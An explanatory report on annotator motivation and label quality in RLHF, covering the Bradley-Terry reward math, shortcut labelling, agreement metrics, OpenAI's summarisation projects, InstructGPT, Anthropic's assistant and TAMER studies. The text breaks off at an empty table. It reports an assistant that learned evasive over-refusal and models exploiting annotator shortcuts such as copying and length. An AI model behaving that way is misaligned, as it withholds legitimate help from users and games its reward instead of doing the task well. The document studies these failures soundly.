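# How annotators' motivation and the feedback they receive affect the quality of human-feedback data

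## What do human labels do in training a model, and what makes a label good?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model on people's judgements of its outputs. People compare or rate the outputs, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict those judgements. The first model, called the policy, then learns to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. Researchers first used RLHF on games and simulated robots. It became widely known with ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in 2022, and developers still use it for qualities that people recognise more easily than they can define, such as a helpful tone or the right amount of caution.

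Annotators, the people who supply the judgements, mostly work on tasks designed by a requester, the researcher or company that commissions the labels and writes the instructions. Often a separate company, called a vendor, recruits and manages the annotators. Projects differ in how much annotators know about the purpose of the work, what they learn about its results, and what they gain from doing it carefully. Any of these differences could change the labels and so affect the model trained on them.

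### From one comparison to a trained model

A preference comparison is a label that records which of two or more outputs an annotator judged better. For example, suppose a user asks a chat model how long cooked rice keeps in the fridge, and the model produces two answers. Answer A is two sentences long and correct. Answer B is five tidy paragraphs long and gives the wrong time, two weeks. An annotator reads both answers and picks one.

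Annotators comparing two answers usually have more than two options. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert's textbook on the method, describes a common five-point scale that runs from "A is much better" through a tie to "B is much better", and an eight-point scale from early work at the AI company Anthropic that doesn't allow a tie. Developers often discard this detail before training and keep only which answer was preferred. The preferred answer may not be a good one, because it only has to be better than the other answer.

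If several annotators have judged the same pair, the requester combines their votes, for instance by majority. The reward model then comes in. It takes the question and one answer and puts out a single number, the score r, and it does this separately for A and for B. To connect the two scores with the annotator's choice, most developers use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

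P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r_A − r_B)

The left side is the probability that an annotator picks A over B. On the right, r_A and r_B are the scores of the two answers, and the sigmoid function, 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), turns any number x into a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 in A's favour gives 73%, and a gap of 2.2 gives 90%. The probability depends only on the gap, so adding ten points to both scores doesn't change it. Sun, Shen and Ton note that the formula has been used since the 1950s to predict who wins in board games and sport, where r stands for a player's skill.

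Training adjusts the reward model to make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible. Each label shifts the gap between the model's scores for two responses, A and B, in favor of the chosen response. The shift is larger when the model gave that choice a low probability. If the model currently gives A a 90% chance, a vote for B moves the gap nine times as far as a vote for A. These shifts cancel out when nine votes in ten go to A, so the model learns to reproduce the proportions in the data. A single careless label therefore has the largest effect where the reward model was already right.

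The annotator has no part in the next stage, in which the policy writes new answers to many questions, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes the wording that scored well more likely. If annotators often picked answers like B, the reward model will have learned to give higher scores for length and polish, and the policy will write long, polished answers to questions that no annotator saw. Some newer methods, such as Direct Preference Optimization, skip the separate reward model and train the policy directly on the comparisons. Coyne (2026) points out in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* that nearly all the questions about what annotators contribute stay the same under these methods.

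### Where human labels enter in 2026, and who supplies them

RLHF is now one of several training stages. The introduction to Lambert's RLHF Book places it between instruction tuning, in which a model imitates worked examples, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks answers to problems such as those in mathematics. Preference training covers much of what a program can't check, especially style and tastes that are hard to quantify. Developers can use another AI model instead of people to make the comparisons. Lambert writes that nobody outside the companies knows the balance of human and AI preference data in the latest models, and that as of 2026 no open model comes with its full human preference data and the methods behind it.

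The companies confirm that people are still involved. European Union rules now require developers to publish a summary of their training data, which the European Commission's *General FAQ* describes as a way to make that data more transparent. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) says that the company and its vendors create data for many kinds of tasks, and that experienced professionals produced examples of real knowledge work. It also says that conversations in ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex may be used for training, depending on users' settings, alongside synthetic data from OpenAI's own models. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), which covers Claude Opus 5, lists preference data for reinforcement learning, users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, and employees' use of internal models. The model's system card says that Anthropic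 hires workers through data work platforms for "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing".

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic says how many preference comparisons it bought or what share came from each source. AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency*, a project that collects these summaries, reports vague and incomplete entries and counts 46 models with no summary.

Lambert gives the fullest account of buying labels from a vendor. Buyer and vendor first agree on a long instruction document that covers corner cases and priorities. A smaller contract, worth about $500,000, might then run for six weeks with weekly deliveries. The first batches serve mainly to calibrate the work, and the buyer expects to discard more of these than of later ones. The answers being compared should come from the current model or a closely related one. A team that discovers a fault in its labels months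 later therefore cannot simply buy better labels for the same answers, because its model has changed since then.

Some people label data without earning a wage. Visitors to Arena, a public website, compare answers from two anonymous models for free, and every user who clicks a thumbs-down button supplies a kind of label. Academic studies often rely on students. These groups differ in expertise and motivation, but datasets seldom record annotators' motivation.

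### Random carelessness against a shared shortcut

The kind of damage bad labels do depends on how they came about. Suppose a pool of careful annotators picks the better of two outputs 90% of the time. If a share c of them starts clicking at random without reading, the pool picks the better output at a rate of 0.9(1 − c) + 0.5c. That rate is 78% when c is 0.3, and it reaches its minimum of 50% when everyone clicks at random. Random clicking therefore weakens the signal without reversing it, and a requester can make up much of the loss by buying more labels.

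Suppose instead that the same share follows a shortcut, an easy rule such as always choosing the longer answer, instead of making the judgement the requester asked for. On the rice question, this rule always gives the wrong answer. The better output then wins 0.9(1 − c) of the votes, which is 63% at c = 0.3. Once c passes four ninths, about 44%, most votes go to the worse output, and buying more labels only makes that wrong result more certain.

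| Share of careless annotators | Better output chosen, random clicking | Two annotators agree, random clicking | Better output chosen, shortcut | Two annotators agree, shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 82% | 90% | 82% |
| 30% | 78% | 66% | 63% | 53% |
| 60% | 66% | 55% | 36% | 54% |
| 90% | 54% | 50% | 9% | 84% |
| 100% | 50% | 50% | 0% | 100% |

The Bradley-Terry formula turns these rates into scores. If all annotators were careful, the reward model would score the better answer 2.2 points higher than the worse one. With 30% random clickers, the lead shrinks to 1.3 points, and with 30% shortcut-takers, to 0.5. Once shortcut-takers exceed 44%, the worse answer scores higher and the policy starts learning to produce worse answers.

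That threshold is lower on harder items. If careful annotators are right 75% of the time, a shortcut's answer wins once a third of the pool uses the shortcut. If they are right 60% of the time, a sixth is enough. Shortcuts therefore do the most harm on hard items, where annotators also have the strongest reason to use them.

The example is simpler than any real dataset. A reward model usually learns from thousands of different items, many with a single label each, so the "majority" forms across similar items rather than on a single item. The shortcut is also hard to spot because the longer answer is often the better one, and on those items an annotator who always picks the longer answer looks excellent.

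The usual statistical allowances for human error cover random mistakes but don't help when the errors all lean the same way. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) describes a "rationality coefficient" that multiplies the score gap in the formula. A high value represents a precise annotator, and a value near zero represents one who chooses at random. Estimating the coefficient requires calibration items whose true scores the requester already knows, and most tasks have none. An early and influential project on games and simulated robots instead assumed that annotators answer at random 10% of the time, which caps the predicted probability of any choice at 95%.

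Annotators often err in the same direction when they label language-model data. Lambert lists preferences for long answers, certain formatting and good openings, and warns that such biases pass easily into the finished model. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds a preference for fluent wrong answers over correct ones. In their survey, Kaufmann and colleagues attribute the pattern to effort, saying that people favour assertive answers over factual ones because checking facts takes outside help. They also describe a simulated robot that learned to behave in a way that looked right only from the annotators' camera angle, an error that came from the annotators' limited view rather than from laziness.

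### What each measure of quality misses

Requesters most often report inter-annotator agreement, which is how often two annotators give the same label to the same item. It is easy to measure because nobody needs to know the right answer, but the table shows that annotators can agree often and still be wrong. On the rice question, a fully careful pool agrees 82% of the time, while a pool in which nine in ten annotators take the shortcut agrees 84% of the time and gets nearly everything wrong.

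Many researchers correct agreement for chance with a statistic called Cohen's kappa, which equals (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement). A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The correction helps identify annotators who agree only because almost every item has the same answer. In *PairPref* (2026), a test of when a chat model should act on a user's remembered preferences, two annotators both marked all 400 preferences as still valid. Their raw agreement was 100%, but their kappa was undefined because chance agreement was also 100%, which makes the formula divide zero by zero. On the harder question of which replies were acceptable, they chose exactly the same set for 62% of the items. Kappa can still be high when annotators share a shortcut. If the longer answer appears on the left half the time, annotators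 who always pick the longer answer agree perfectly, chance agreement is 50%, and kappa is 1.

Low agreement is just as hard to interpret. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) had 33 computer science students label 720 pairs of chat-model answers, with two students labeling each pair. The two chose the same option (A, B or neither) 59% of the time, for a kappa of 0.40. The students also scored each answer from 1 to 5, and the choices implied by those scores agreed about as well, with a kappa of 0.38. The two methods produced disagreement on mostly different pairs, with an overlap of 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, whereas pairs that were simply ambiguous should have caused disagreement both times. Students' direct choices also matched the choices implied by their own scores only 60% of the time.

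Some of the disagreement in that study was by design, because the instructions were left loose to let the students use their own idea of quality. It still shows how much depends on the way a requester asks the question. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) likewise finds that the typical annotator routinely gives inconsistent answers to similar prompts. When Dsouza and Kovatchev had language models do the labelling, the models agreed with each other more than the students had, which the researchers read as a possible sign of shared bias rather than better labels.

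Whether disagreement is a fault depends on the annotators' role, and Coyne distinguishes three. Annotators may stand in for the designers, answering as they would. They may supply evidence, either about a fact or about what the public thinks. Or they may have authority to decide, as a representative sample of the people affected. Agreement is a sensible test for stand-ins and for annotators giving evidence about a fact. But when the aim is to learn what a population prefers, a pool that agrees on everything probably doesn't represent it, because careful annotators can differ on matters such as whether they want short or long answers.

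Researcher-annotator agreement is how often an annotator's label matches the one the researchers would give, so it suits the stand-in role. Its ceiling is well below 100%, because researchers often disagree with each other. Kaufmann and colleagues report that researchers on an OpenAI summarisation task matched each other in only 73% of cases. They also report that annotators on OpenAI's later instruction-following work matched each other 72.6% of the time, after a screening that favoured people who agreed with researchers. If all items were equally hard, 73% agreement would mean that each person picks the better output about 84% of the time, a little worse than the careful annotators in the worked example. The measure also doesn't reveal the researchers' own mistakes.

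Gold questions make the same comparison easy enough to run all day. These are items whose accepted answer the requester already knows, mixed into the ordinary work. They catch random clickers quickly, since someone guessing between two options has about a 1% chance of getting nine or more right out of ten. But if the accepted answer is usually the longer one, annotators who just pick the longer answer will pass too, so a gold set has to include items like the rice question, on which that rule fails. Requesters have a reason to leave such items out, since they want answers that nobody can dispute. *BenchPreS* (2026), a test of whether chat models know when to apply a user's preferences, kept only items on which three annotators were unanimous and dropped those that people could read differently. That is defensible for a benchmark, but a gold set made that way would barely test how annotators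 handle close calls.

The most direct measure of label quality is the performance of the trained model. Lambert says that buyers hope to see new data visibly improving the model by the fourth or fifth week of a contract. The test is slow and expensive, and it rarely identifies a cause. A model may fail to improve because the labels are poor or because the team's training setup is not ready, which Lambert warns can happen on a team's first attempt. The result also depends on who judges the model. If the evaluators share the annotators' preference for long answers, a model that has learned to ramble will appear to have improved. A check that does not rely on the same kind of rater, such as whether the rice advice is true, is more useful.

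### What a requester can change

A requester can try to reduce the share of careless annotators by explaining what the work is for, for example that their choices will train an assistant that people will ask about food safety. An annotator who knows this has a reason to notice the two weeks in answer B. The explanation doesn't help someone who reads carefully but doesn't know how long rice keeps.

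Showing annotators results is a separate step and can take different forms. Performance feedback is information about the quality of their own labels, for example that they missed the error in answer B, and it can correct an honest mistake. A progress display shows how the model they are training is doing. It might keep them interested, but it gives them little information about which of their labels were wrong.

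Annotators can also gain from doing the work well, through a bonus, continued employment, or intrinsic motivation, which is the satisfaction of a task that is interesting or worthwhile in itself. Payment depends on what the requester measures. If most annotators in a pool take the shortcut, a bonus for agreeing with other annotators pays people to take it too.

Real projects rarely change only one of these at a time. A bonus for correct answers to gold questions also gives annotators feedback on how they are doing, and a researcher who calls to discuss mistakes will probably explain the purpose of the work too. When labels improve after such a change, researchers can't tell from the improvement alone which part of the change caused it.

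## What went wrong when OpenAI first outsourced summary comparisons, and what did it change?

In 2019, researchers at OpenAI applied RLHF to written language, buying their comparisons from Scale AI, a vendor that passes labelling work to freelancers. Annotators strongly preferred the resulting model's summaries to human-written ones, but the researchers distrusted the model. In 2020, an overlapping team returned to summarisation, managed its annotators much more closely, and got labels that matched its own judgement far better. Both projects collected preference data on real language-model outputs, so they are directly relevant to RLHF, though the models were small and the tasks narrow.

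### How the 2019 project collected its labels

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained a version of OpenAI's GPT-2 on four tasks. Two were to write the next few words of a passage from a book, in either a happy or a vividly descriptive style. The other two were to summarize Reddit posts and to summarize news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. On every task, an annotator read the source text and picked the best of four outputs. The researchers offered four outputs instead of two so that annotators would get more use out of each reading.

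The instructions were only a few lines long. For Reddit posts, the researchers asked for a summary that was useful, stated the important points accurately and made sense on its own. Annotators were to count a summary as bad if it contained information absent from the post. For news, the researchers added a warning about invented quotations. They also gave Scale about 100 comparisons of their own. The printed instructions don't mention a model or what the labels were for.

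Scale handled the quality control. It taught the task to a few trusted annotators, collected items on which several of them agreed, and mixed these into the freelancers' ordinary work as gold questions. It kept a running estimate of each freelancer's reliability and removed those who did badly.

For most of the summary work, labelling and training ran at the same time. Annotators first judged outputs from the original model, and the reward model learned from their choices. Once policy training began, the system kept sending annotators new outputs from the current policy. It retrained the reward model 19 more times, each time on all the labels so far, and paused policy training whenever labelling fell behind schedule. Scale therefore had to return answers quickly. The researchers asked for the same speed even on runs that collected all their labels beforehand, because they had expected collecting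 labels during training to be essential.

### A summariser that copied

On the style tasks, annotators preferred continuations from the model trained on 5,000 comparisons over those from the original model 88% of the time for happiness and 86% for description.

Ziegler and colleagues used 60,000 labels to train a model to write summaries. They then asked three annotators per article to compare the model's summary with one written by a person, and took the majority vote. The model won 96% of the time on Reddit posts and 84% on news. These scores worried the researchers because the model mostly copied whole sentences from the source, 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% on news.

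The model copied somewhat selectively. Its summaries began with the first three words of the source for 28% of Reddit posts, but for only 0.2% of posts that opened with a greeting or filler word such as "hi" or "so". The original model also skipped such openings, so the trained model may not have learned this from the annotators. Annotators still slightly preferred a simple rule that takes the first three sentences of the text over the model trained on 60,000 human judgements. The rule won 55% of the votes on Reddit posts and 60% on news.

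Copying did make the summaries more truthful. OpenAI's researchers checked 30 summaries from each dataset. The copying model's statements were all supported in 26 of the Reddit summaries and 29 of the news summaries, compared with 8 and 19 for a model trained on human-written summaries. The second model paraphrased more, but it often introduced errors by swapping names or merging sentences.

### Why the annotators rewarded copying

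Part of the problem could have arisen even with careful annotators, because the researchers had told them to penalise inaccuracy but had not told them to penalise copying. The original model sometimes copied, and annotators chose its copied summaries because they were accurate. Training on those choices then made copying more common.

Ziegler and colleagues thought this was incomplete, because annotators also preferred copied text to summaries that people had written. They suspected that annotators were mainly checking for copying, which is much easier and faster than judging whether a summary covers the right points. They inferred this from the annotators' choices, without observing or interviewing them, so it remains a hypothesis.

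Scale's gold questions were poorly suited to catching annotators who looked only for copying. The questions came from items on which trusted annotators already agreed, and a copied summary is usually accurate, so someone using this shortcut could often pick the accepted answer. The gold questions also showed outputs from the original model, so they looked like ordinary items at the start of a run but became recognisable as the policy changed. An annotator could in principle have read only the gold questions carefully.

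The speed of the process made these weaknesses worse. By the time Scale identified a poor annotator, the reward model might already have learned from that person's labels, and the researchers often noticed a drop in quality only after a run had ended, sometimes long after. In an earlier version of the task, which asked for scores from 1 to 10, annotators could get past the filter with a cruder strategy when most scores clustered at 7 or 8.

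OpenAI concluded that data quality had limited its results. It planned to collect labels in batches, so that Scale would have time to check one batch before the next round of training. It also wanted less ambiguous questions. An annotator choosing among four flawed summaries has to weigh a missing point against a clumsy sentence or a small error, and honest people weigh these differently. OpenAI proposed asking annotators to describe a problem with a summary or suggest a correction. Two people may disagree about which problem is worst but still agree that both problems are real.

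### How far the annotators were from the researchers

The researchers later measured agreement on two of the four tasks by having two authors label the same 100 items per task. With four options, random clicking would produce 25% agreement.

On Reddit summaries, an annotator and an author picked the same output 38% of the time (±5 points), compared with 46% (±2) for two annotators and 61% (±5) for two authors. On the happiness task, an annotator and an author agreed 44% of the time (±5), compared with 38% (±2) for two annotators and 62% (±5) for two authors.

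If annotators are simply noisier than the authors, they should agree with the authors more often than with each other, as they did on the happiness task. On Reddit summaries they agreed with each other more often than with the authors, which is what a shared shortcut would produce. This evidence is weak because the gap is only eight points and the agreement figures rest on few items. The paper also reports some of these figures inconsistently. Its main text gives 38% and 46% as author-annotator agreement on the happiness and Reddit tasks, whereas the more detailed appendix gives them as agreement between two annotators.

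All 100 items showed outputs from the original model, so the check didn't cover the heavily copied summaries that annotators saw later in training. Low agreement also doesn't always make labels useless. Annotators on the happiness task agreed with each other even less often, but 5,000 of their labels were enough to train a model that people preferred by a wide margin. Random disagreement tends to cancel out over thousands of labels. However, the people who judged that model also came from Scale, and the authors called it "perilous" to test a model with the same pool of annotators that trained it.

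### The run that went wrong overnight

One failure in the 2019 project came from a coding error, not careless labels. The policy's training score combined the reward model's score with a penalty that grew as the policy's wording drifted away from ordinary text. While reorganising the code for the happiness task, the team introduced a bug that reversed the sign of both the reward and the penalty. Reversing only the reward would usually have produced gibberish, but with both reversed, the policy was trained to produce fluent English of the kind annotators liked least.

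The researchers had told annotators to rate sexually explicit text as strongly negative, but the model soon wrote only such text, even when the opening passage was innocent. The researchers were asleep and discovered the problem only after the run had finished. They suggested letting any annotator halt a training run, much as Toyota's Andon cord lets any assembly-line worker stop production.

The proposal implies that annotators could see the bad outputs while the authors slept. Scale's system accepted only a choice among the four outputs, so an annotator shown four explicit continuations had to pick one, despite the instruction never to choose such text. A stop button would have solved this problem. It would have worked better if annotators had known that a model was learning from their answers, since an annotator who thinks the texts come from a fixed collection has little reason to raise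 an alarm.

### The 2020 procedure

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, started from the 2019 mismatch between what the researchers wanted and what annotators rewarded. They defined a good summary as one they themselves judged good, and hired annotators because they could not make all the comparisons themselves. In Coyne's terms, the annotators stood in for the designers.

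The researchers first compared many summaries of Reddit posts themselves. They then hired a few annotators to do the same and discussed the disagreements before drafting instructions for a larger group. The instructions listed the qualities of a good summary in rough order of importance, from capturing the essence of the post down to matching its style. The researchers warned that no fixed rule settles the trade-offs between these qualities and that annotators would learn to make them through practice and feedback.

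Annotators came from Upwork, a freelancing platform, and from two labelling companies, Lionbridge and Scale. OpenAI was still outsourcing the work, partly to the same vendor, but its researchers now dealt with the annotators directly. Each new annotator received paid training on a shared set of items. On some of these, the annotator learned immediately which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The researchers kept the annotators who reached a minimum speed and level of agreement with them.

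Annotators did their ordinary work in large batches on a website the researchers had built. They wrote down what each summary seemed to mean before seeing the post, which exposed ambiguities that are easy to miss after reading it. This probably also made it harder to judge summaries only by how closely they copied the post. Annotators then read the post and marked on a nine-point scale which summary was better and how confident they were.

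Between 10% and 20% of each annotator's items came from a pool that others also labelled. The researchers used these items to estimate quality and showed annotators cases where they had disagreed with others. They also occasionally labelled items themselves to measure how closely each annotator agreed with them. Annotators could ask questions and discuss hard cases in a shared chat room or at office hours, and the researchers occasionally held one-on-one video calls about disagreements. The researchers fired the lowest performers and kept good annotators for the whole project.

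The researchers paid people by the hour rather than per comparison. This removed the direct reward for rushing, though the minimum speed still put some pressure on them to work quickly. The earlier paper doesn't describe how Scale paid its freelancers in 2019.

Collecting about 65,000 comparisons this way took thousands of annotator hours and a lot of researcher time. The largest 2019 summary runs used a similar number of labels. The later paper names 36 of the contractors in its acknowledgements, whereas the 2019 paper thanks people at Scale.

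### What the agreement figures show

On one set of comparisons, annotators agreed with researchers 77% of the time (±2 points), while researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time (±4 points). The difference is within the margin of error, and the researchers had trained annotators to match their choices and then kept those who did, so the higher figure doesn't mean the annotators were better than the researchers at comparing summaries.

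The figures also cover only pairs of summaries from one model. Stiennon and colleagues chose this subset because researchers had labelled the most items in it. They estimated agreement across the whole set of training labels at 73% (±3). Agreement ranged from about 65% for the weakest annotators on the hardest pairs to about 85% for the strongest on the easiest. All of these figures exclude pairs on which either person was indifferent.

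The raw agreement percentages of the two projects aren't comparable. Annotators in 2020 chose between two summaries, so random clicking would give 50% agreement, compared with 25% in the other project. The chance correction used in Cohen's kappa puts both on the same scale. The 2020 column covers the set with the 77% figure.

| Who is compared | Happiness task, 2019 | Reddit summaries, 2019 | Reddit summaries, 2020 |
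|---|---|---|---|
| Two annotators | 0.17 | 0.28 | 0.37 |
| Annotator and researcher | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.54 |
| Two researchers | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.46 |

Researchers agreed with each other about equally often in both projects, which suggests that the items were similarly difficult, but agreement between annotators and researchers on Reddit summaries tripled from the first project to the second. In 2020, annotators also agreed with researchers more than with each other, reversing the earlier pattern, so the remaining disagreement looks more like individual noise than a shared rule. Consistent with this, taking the most common answer of three annotators raised agreement with researchers from 72% to 77%.

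Some disagreements between annotators were reasonable differences of opinion. For example, seven annotators compared summaries of a Reddit post by a woman who dreaded shopping for a wedding dress. Four chose a summary that covered more of the post but misstated her doubts, and three chose an accurate summary that missed the main point.

### Were the 2019 annotators wrong?

Annotators also came to judge copied text differently, at least on Reddit posts. In 2019 they preferred the first three sentences of a post to the human-written summary 97% of the time, but in 2020 annotators rated such copied summaries poorly. Better human-written summaries may explain part of the change, since Stiennon and colleagues had dropped very short ones, which were usually of low quality.

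Like their predecessors, the 2020 annotators preferred the first three sentences of a news article to a human-written summary. They gave the copied sentences an average of 6.23 out of 7 and the summaries 5.54. Length explained most of the gap. The researchers then examined a sample of 143 judgements, focusing on 20 in which an annotator had scored the copied sentences at least three points higher. In 13 of these, the human-written summary left out a key point, often because its author assumed readers had seen the headline. In 10, it contained information that wasn't in the article. The researchers concluded that the annotators had judged reasonably.

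This weakens the 2019 diagnosis. The 2019 instructions had also told annotators to penalize summaries for including information that wasn't in the source, so a careful annotator would have rejected many human-written news summaries. The preference for copied news sentences is therefore poor evidence of laziness. The low agreement with researchers on Reddit posts is better evidence that something was wrong, but annotators could have been either taking shortcuts or misunderstanding the task.

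### Why the comparison can't identify the cause

The 2020 models also copied less than the 2019 summariser, but the annotators may have had little to do with that. Every 2020 policy started from a model already trained on human-written summaries. Ziegler and colleagues had tried the same starting point with their own annotators, and whole-sentence copying fell to 6% on Reddit posts and 30% on news. Their annotators still preferred the model that copied more, by 80% to 20% on Reddit posts and 74% to 26% on news.

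OpenAI changed too much between the two projects to show what improved the labels. It moved to batches, cut the options from four to two, wrote fuller instructions, added paid training and explained feedback, opened direct contact with annotators and selected people by agreement. The pay may have changed too. Several of these changes could each have produced much of the gain alone. For example, removing the poor annotators from a pool raises average agreement even if nobody improves, and the feedback would appear to have worked.

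In the 2020 paper, researchers agreed with each other on 65% to 80% of comparisons, depending on difficulty, but on about 95% of those they had discussed together. This shows that discussion can bring people to the same answer on a comparison, but not that they would also agree on the next one.

Most batches also included a standard comparison between one model's summaries and human-written ones, so that the researchers would notice if annotators' tastes drifted. The preference stayed roughly constant, so continuing feedback didn't visibly shift what annotators liked on average. Any learning may have happened mostly during the initial training. Leaving out the weaker annotators' labels did not improve the reward model, so those labels did no obvious harm.

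To isolate the effect of explained feedback, a requester would have to give it to a random half of new annotators, keep everyone regardless of performance, and compare the two halves on fresh items. Stiennon and colleagues did not run this test, and most controlled tests of performance feedback have used other kinds of tasks.

### Screening at OpenAI, lighter supervision at Anthropic

OpenAI reused much of this procedure for InstructGPT, a version of its GPT-3 model trained to follow written instructions and a predecessor of ChatGPT. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale, trained them, wrote detailed instructions and answered questions in a chat room. The work now covered a wide range of customers' requests to OpenAI's models, some on sensitive subjects.

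The researchers added a four-part screening test. They measured how often candidates agreed with them on which texts were sensitive and on how to rank outputs. They also graded candidates' written answers to delicate requests and asked which topics or cultural groups each candidate felt able to judge. The rough cutoffs were 75% agreement on the first two parts and an average of 6 out of 7 on the written answers, but the final choice was subjective.

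The annotators who passed screening agreed with each other 72.6% of the time (±1.5 points). For a separate check, the researchers hired unscreened annotators from the same vendors and used none of their labels for training. These unscreened annotators agreed with each other 77.3% of the time (±1.3 points).

Screened annotators agreed with each other less than unscreened ones did, but screening may not be the reason. The researchers didn't assign people to the two groups at random, and the groups probably didn't do the same work. The researchers used the unscreened group's labels only for evaluation, where annotators often compare models of very different quality and the choice is easier. The instructions also differed, since annotators put helpfulness first when labelling training data and truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. Even without those differences, higher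 agreement would not make the unscreened group better annotators. The researchers had selected the screened annotators for sensitivity to what different groups of people might find offensive, and a team that notices more kinds of problem may well disagree more. Agreement between each group and the researchers would have been more informative.

The screened and unscreened annotators had similar preferences, choosing InstructGPT's outputs over those of the older GPT-3 at about the same rate. Separately, the researchers divided their training annotators into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. These models correctly predicted 69.6% of the left-out group's choices, compared with 72.4% for the groups they were trained on.

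Ouyang and colleagues also surveyed their annotators anonymously. Of the 19 who answered, 18 found the work enjoyable and engaging, 17 thought the pay was fair, and all said the instructions were clear. They appreciated the researchers' help and communication, though about a third found the work repetitive. The survey was voluntary, so people who disliked the job may not have replied. Because it was anonymous, the researchers could not link a person's enjoyment to the quality of their labels.

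Anthropic supervised its annotators more lightly in the same year. According to *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), crowd workers held open-ended conversations with a model and chose the more helpful and honest of two replies. In conversations meant to provoke bad behaviour, they chose the more harmful reply. The researchers guessed that people who wrote well and had interesting conversations would also judge replies well, so they assessed workers mainly on how sophisticated and varied their dialogues were and did not filter anyone by agreement or any other direct measure of label quality.

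Anthropic's researchers later found that workers agreed with them about 63% of the time on average, a rate the researchers called poor compared with OpenAI's results. Corrected for chance, agreement was 0.26, about half the value for the best-studied comparisons in the 2020 summary project. Lighter supervision is only one possible explanation for the difference, since open conversation may be harder to judge than summaries of short posts.

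*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports that Anthropic's assistant still improved on almost all of the language tests, with the reward model and policy updated weekly on fresh labels. That schedule resembled the batches OpenAI had adopted after 2019, so moving to batches evidently does not guarantee high agreement.

One systematic fault did reach the finished assistant. *Constitutional AI*, a later Anthropic paper, reported that the assistant often refused to answer controversial questions and, after one objectionable request, could keep giving evasive replies for the rest of the conversation. The paper traced this to crowd workers, who had rewarded evasive answers to harmful requests. As with copying, the workers may have been doing what the researchers asked. A refusal is rarely the more harmful of two replies, and workers asked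 only about harm can't give credit for a useful answer.

### Separate questions, and later disclosures

Requesters can avoid some of this trouble by changing the question they ask annotators. *Safe RLHF* (2023) compared two ways of labelling the same set of model responses. Annotators agreed with each other 61.65% of the time when they gave a single overall preference. When they judged helpfulness and safety separately, they agreed 69.00% of the time on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety, and they also agreed more with the researchers. This comparison is cleaner than the one between OpenAI's two summary projects because the rest of the labelling procedure stayed the same. It also supports the complaint of Ziegler and colleagues that a single choice forces annotators to make trade-offs nobody has defined, a source of disagreement that better motivation would not have removed.

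Some of the 2020 practices survive in more recent commercial work. For example, the vendor contracts that Lambert describes include long instructions and early calibration batches. The training summaries that OpenAI and Anthropic published in 2026 cover where their human data comes from, but not how they train annotators or how often annotators agree with their researchers.

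## Does showing annotators the model's progress improve its training?

The controlled experiments on showing people a model's progress used games and simulated robots, and none asked people to judge text. In these experiments, one person usually trains one agent (a program that chooses actions, such as where to put a falling block) and sees its behaviour change within minutes. Neither of OpenAI's summarization projects tested whether annotators label better when they can watch the model improve.

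### How a person trains an agent with TAMER

Most of these experiments used TAMER, a method that W. Bradley Knox and Peter Stone published in 2009. A person watches an agent play and presses one key to reward a move or another to punish it. In the Tetris version, each press counts as +1 or −1, and pressing a key several times strengthens the judgement. The agent uses the total as a label for the move it has just made.

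From these labels, the agent learns to predict what the person will press. It describes each possible placement of a block with 46 numbers, called features, such as the change in the height of each column and in the number of holes. The prediction is a weighted sum of the features:

predicted reward = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + w₄₆f₄₆

After each label, the agent adjusts every weight:

new weight = old weight + learning rate × (label − predicted reward) × feature

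If the agent predicts a reward of 0.2 for a placement and the person presses the reward key once, the label is 1 and the error is 0.8. The agent then raises its prediction for that placement and for others with similar features. When the next block appears, the agent predicts the reward for every possible placement and picks the one with the highest prediction.

A TAMER agent considers only the reward it predicts for its next move, whereas most reinforcement learning agents try to maximize their total reward over many moves. Knox and Stone reasoned that a person who approves of a move has already thought about where it leads, so the agent doesn't need to add up later rewards itself.

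TAMER's prediction of human reward serves much the same purpose as the reward model in RLHF, but the person giving feedback has a very different experience. A TAMER trainer rates single moves instead of comparing outputs, and the agent's next move already reflects the last key press. A trainer who rewards a bad move by mistake will probably see the agent repeat it, and can then punish that move.

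Trainers tend to lose interest. Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues note in *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) that in several TAMER studies people gave a lot of feedback early in training and very little later. A group including some of the same researchers had already tried to keep trainers involved by showing them how the agent was doing.

### Two graphs in a Tetris experiment

Li, Hung and colleagues first described the experiment in a 2013 conference paper, *Using Informative Behavior to Increase Engagement in the TAMER Framework*. Li, Whiteson and colleagues (2015) published a fuller analysis of the same data in *Using informative behavior to increase engagement while learning from human reward*.

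The researchers recruited 70 people from more than ten countries through email, Facebook, flyers and posters, and randomly assigned them to three groups. They told everyone to train an agent to play Tetris, and let people train as often as they liked for seven days. They dropped 19 people who never started or accidentally trained more than one agent, which left 51.

One group used the ordinary TAMER screen. A second group also saw the agent's progress in a bar graph above the game, with one bar for each game the agent had played, showing how many lines it had cleared. A third group saw a similar-looking graph of the agent's uncertainty about each move. The researchers expected both graphs to make people train for longer and give more feedback, and so produce better agents.

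To measure what the agents had learned, the researchers froze each one and had it play 20 games without its trainer. The table gives the averages. The first three measures are relative to the group that saw no graph.

| | No graph | Lines cleared | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
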